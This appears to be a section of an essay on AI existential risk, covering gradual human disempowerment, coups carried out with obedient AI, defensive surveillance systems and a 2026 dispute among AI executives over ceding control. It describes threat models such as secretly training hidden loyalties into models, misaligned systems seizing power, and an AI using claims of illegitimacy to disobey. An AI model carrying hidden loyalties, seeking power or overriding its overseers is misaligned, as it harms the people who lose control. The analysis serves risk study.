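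In response to an earlier scenario of this kind by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Otto Barten argued that AI systems with different owners and duties would check one another. If a "CEO AI" let its factory use so much oxygen that people suffered, a "journalist AI" would have good reason to report it, and a policymaker AI would make rules against it. Barten expected the systems' goals to conflict as much as people's do now, which would preserve a balance of power. He also thought the change would be slow enough for governments to regulate by trial and error.

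Kulveit and colleagues respond to the idea of checks and balances by arguing that institutions can corrupt as well as correct one another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence governments and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on their work.

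Barten's example is persuasive because everybody needs oxygen and would notice if it ran short. A journalist AI is less likely to stop voters from losing a little influence each year. It also has an owner, and if its newspaper gets its advertising from companies run by CEO AIs, competition may protect those companies from one another without protecting readers.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and AI can invest on their behalf. Most people might end up with little power, but Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. If alignment works, they will have honest superhuman advisers to warn them. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans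 lose power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that formal power can stop giving its holder real control. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. An AI working for a ministry might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister. Another reader pointed out that English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

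One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI does as it pleases afterwards. Leaders who refused could fall behind those who accepted.

Others doubt that AI can replace people so completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, governments would still need many officials, which would rule out complete replacement. But the oil states suggest a government can become less responsive to its people long before it stops needing them altogether.

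Davidson's objection makes it much less likely that every human will lose power, but not much less likely that nearly all of the world's eight billion people will. If a few dozen people made every important decision forever, humanity as a whole would still have lost control of its future.

### Taking power with obedient AI

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from many people, and those people may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

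Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers, officials and hackers whose cooperation a coup requires. A small group could gain control of the necessary systems in several ways:

- A head of state might openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Somebody at an AI company might secretly train a hidden loyalty into a model. Armed forces and ministries would then adopt it without knowing, and the model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped to build.
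- The leaders of an AI project might keep its most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan and carry out the coup.

Once in power, the group would be hard to remove. It would have no human guards who could change sides, and a general strike would achieve little if AI did most of the work.

A coup is an attack in the ordinary sense, but the defence argument tends to leave coups out because it assumes that aligned systems are defenders. An aligned system obeys its legitimate overseers, and it is unclear what such a system should do when a lawful president gives an unlawful order. If the system obeys, better alignment makes the coup easier.

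In the earlier compute example, misaligned systems had 2 per cent of all compute. Suppose one company controls 40 per cent of the aligned compute and its chief executive uses all of it to try to seize power, while the misaligned systems attack too. Even if every other aligned system joined the defence, the defenders would have only 1.4 times as much compute as the attackers.

Competition between AI developers should make a coup harder. If several companies have models of similar strength, rivals could help expose or resist the plot. But the plotters need to be stronger only within one country, and a president already commands an army, while AI companies have none. Rival models would help little if the armed forces had installed only the president's preferred system.

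A dictatorship in one country is not an existential catastrophe, because the rest of the world remains free and may outlast it. For it to become one, the rulers would have to dominate other countries, or similar coups would have to succeed in all the leading states. Their rule would also have to be permanent. Many past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country defeated them in a war. AI could make it much harder for an army to change sides, but it would not necessarily protect a regime from a stronger neighbour.

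Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. Refusals help only as long as the plotters can't retrain the system. They also require the AI to judge which orders are legitimate, and it could judge wrongly or use a claim of illegitimacy as an excuse to disobey.

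An attempted coup could also help misaligned AI. One commenter argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems in order to seize power, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time.

### When the defence becomes the danger

Suppose governments respond to a near-disaster by building AI systems that inspect data centres, laboratory orders and private messages, and can shut down anything suspicious. To stop every dangerous system, these defenders must be stronger than any attacker. They must also keep monitoring because a new attacker could appear at any time, which means there is never an obvious moment to switch them off.

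Defensive AI systems could also find the organisers of a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state able to predict and prevent unrest would remove the threat of revolution, which has restrained rulers for millennia, even if crime fell and public services improved. If the defensive systems turned out to be misaligned, or a faction took control of them, nobody else would be strong enough to stop them.

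Even a small yearly risk that somebody permanently captures the defensive systems would add up over a century. To keep the total risk to 3 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.03 per cent.

Rivalry between states may push even reluctant governments towards autonomous weapons. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CBS discussion in February that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first. Such weapons would better protect a democracy against foreign armies, but would leave it with fewer soldiers able to refuse an illegal order at home.

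Many defences do not give anyone this much power. Air filters and verified software protect people without surveillance, and Boaz Barak's version of the defence argument relies on many separate defenders.

This reply is most convincing if attacks are fairly easy to stop. Air filters would not stop a bomb made from household materials. People would have to find the bomb-maker before the attack, which could take something close to Bostrom's preventive policing. The pressure for permanent surveillance would be greatest where attack has the advantage. Someone who expects defence to be easy can reasonably worry less about such surveillance, but anyone who expects defenders to succeed even against very cheap weapons should worry more, because that success would probably take a great deal of policing.

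### Would people hand over power willingly?

*Keep The Future Human* predicts that people will "lose (or cede)" control to AI on the present course. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should cede control.

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball urged the audience to reject this consensus, and in November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, as a personal view.

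*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected AI to rule humanity permanently once superintelligence existed. "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go," the employee said. The employee would have preferred a different outcome but thought this one much better than everyone dying.

On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is clearly better at preventing deaths, refusing to use it means more people die. In February, Amodei had said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that it trains its model Claude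 not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of rival companies had spoken against a transfer of power without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug would often save lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different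 in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with this criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Wang, Altman and Amodei all publicly oppose letting AI run society, and the report about Anthropic's employees relies on unnamed sources. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that a transfer of control will happen, though it is good evidence that people inside AI companies take the possibility seriously.

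Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task may also be hard to maintain. Choosing which patients get a hospital bed is both a task and part of governing. Mills notes that in a 2024 essay Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans".

Davidson thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Whether the transfer is an existential catastrophe depends largely on whether people could reverse it. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can take back control, but a country whose last experienced judges and tax officials retired 30 years ago might have nobody able to do their work, even if it still had the legal right to replace its AI systems.

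### What the low estimates leave out

The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by definition excludes gradual disempowerment, coups and permanent surveillance unless almost everyone also dies. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent in Rosenberg and colleagues' study excludes these outcomes unless they lead to extinction or a lasting collapse of the population or economy.

The Good Judgment superforecasters' 1 per cent and Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate include permanent loss of power, but only to misaligned systems that seek it. They therefore leave out coups and surveillance that rely on obedient AI, as well as gradual disempowerment in which no system seeks power. Belrose and Pope's 1 per cent and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 per cent exclude misuse, including coups by people using obedient AI. Bentham's Bulldog counts disempowerment only if misaligned AI causes it.

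It is reasonable to estimate one kind of risk at a time, but the result is not the total risk. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophic attack by misaligned AI at 2 per cent, and gives gradual disempowerment, a permanent coup and permanent control by defensive systems a 1 per cent chance each. If the four are independent, the total is 4.9 per cent, which is no longer a low estimate. Better defences against misaligned AI could reduce the 2 per cent, but they might increase the risk of permanent control by defensive systems.
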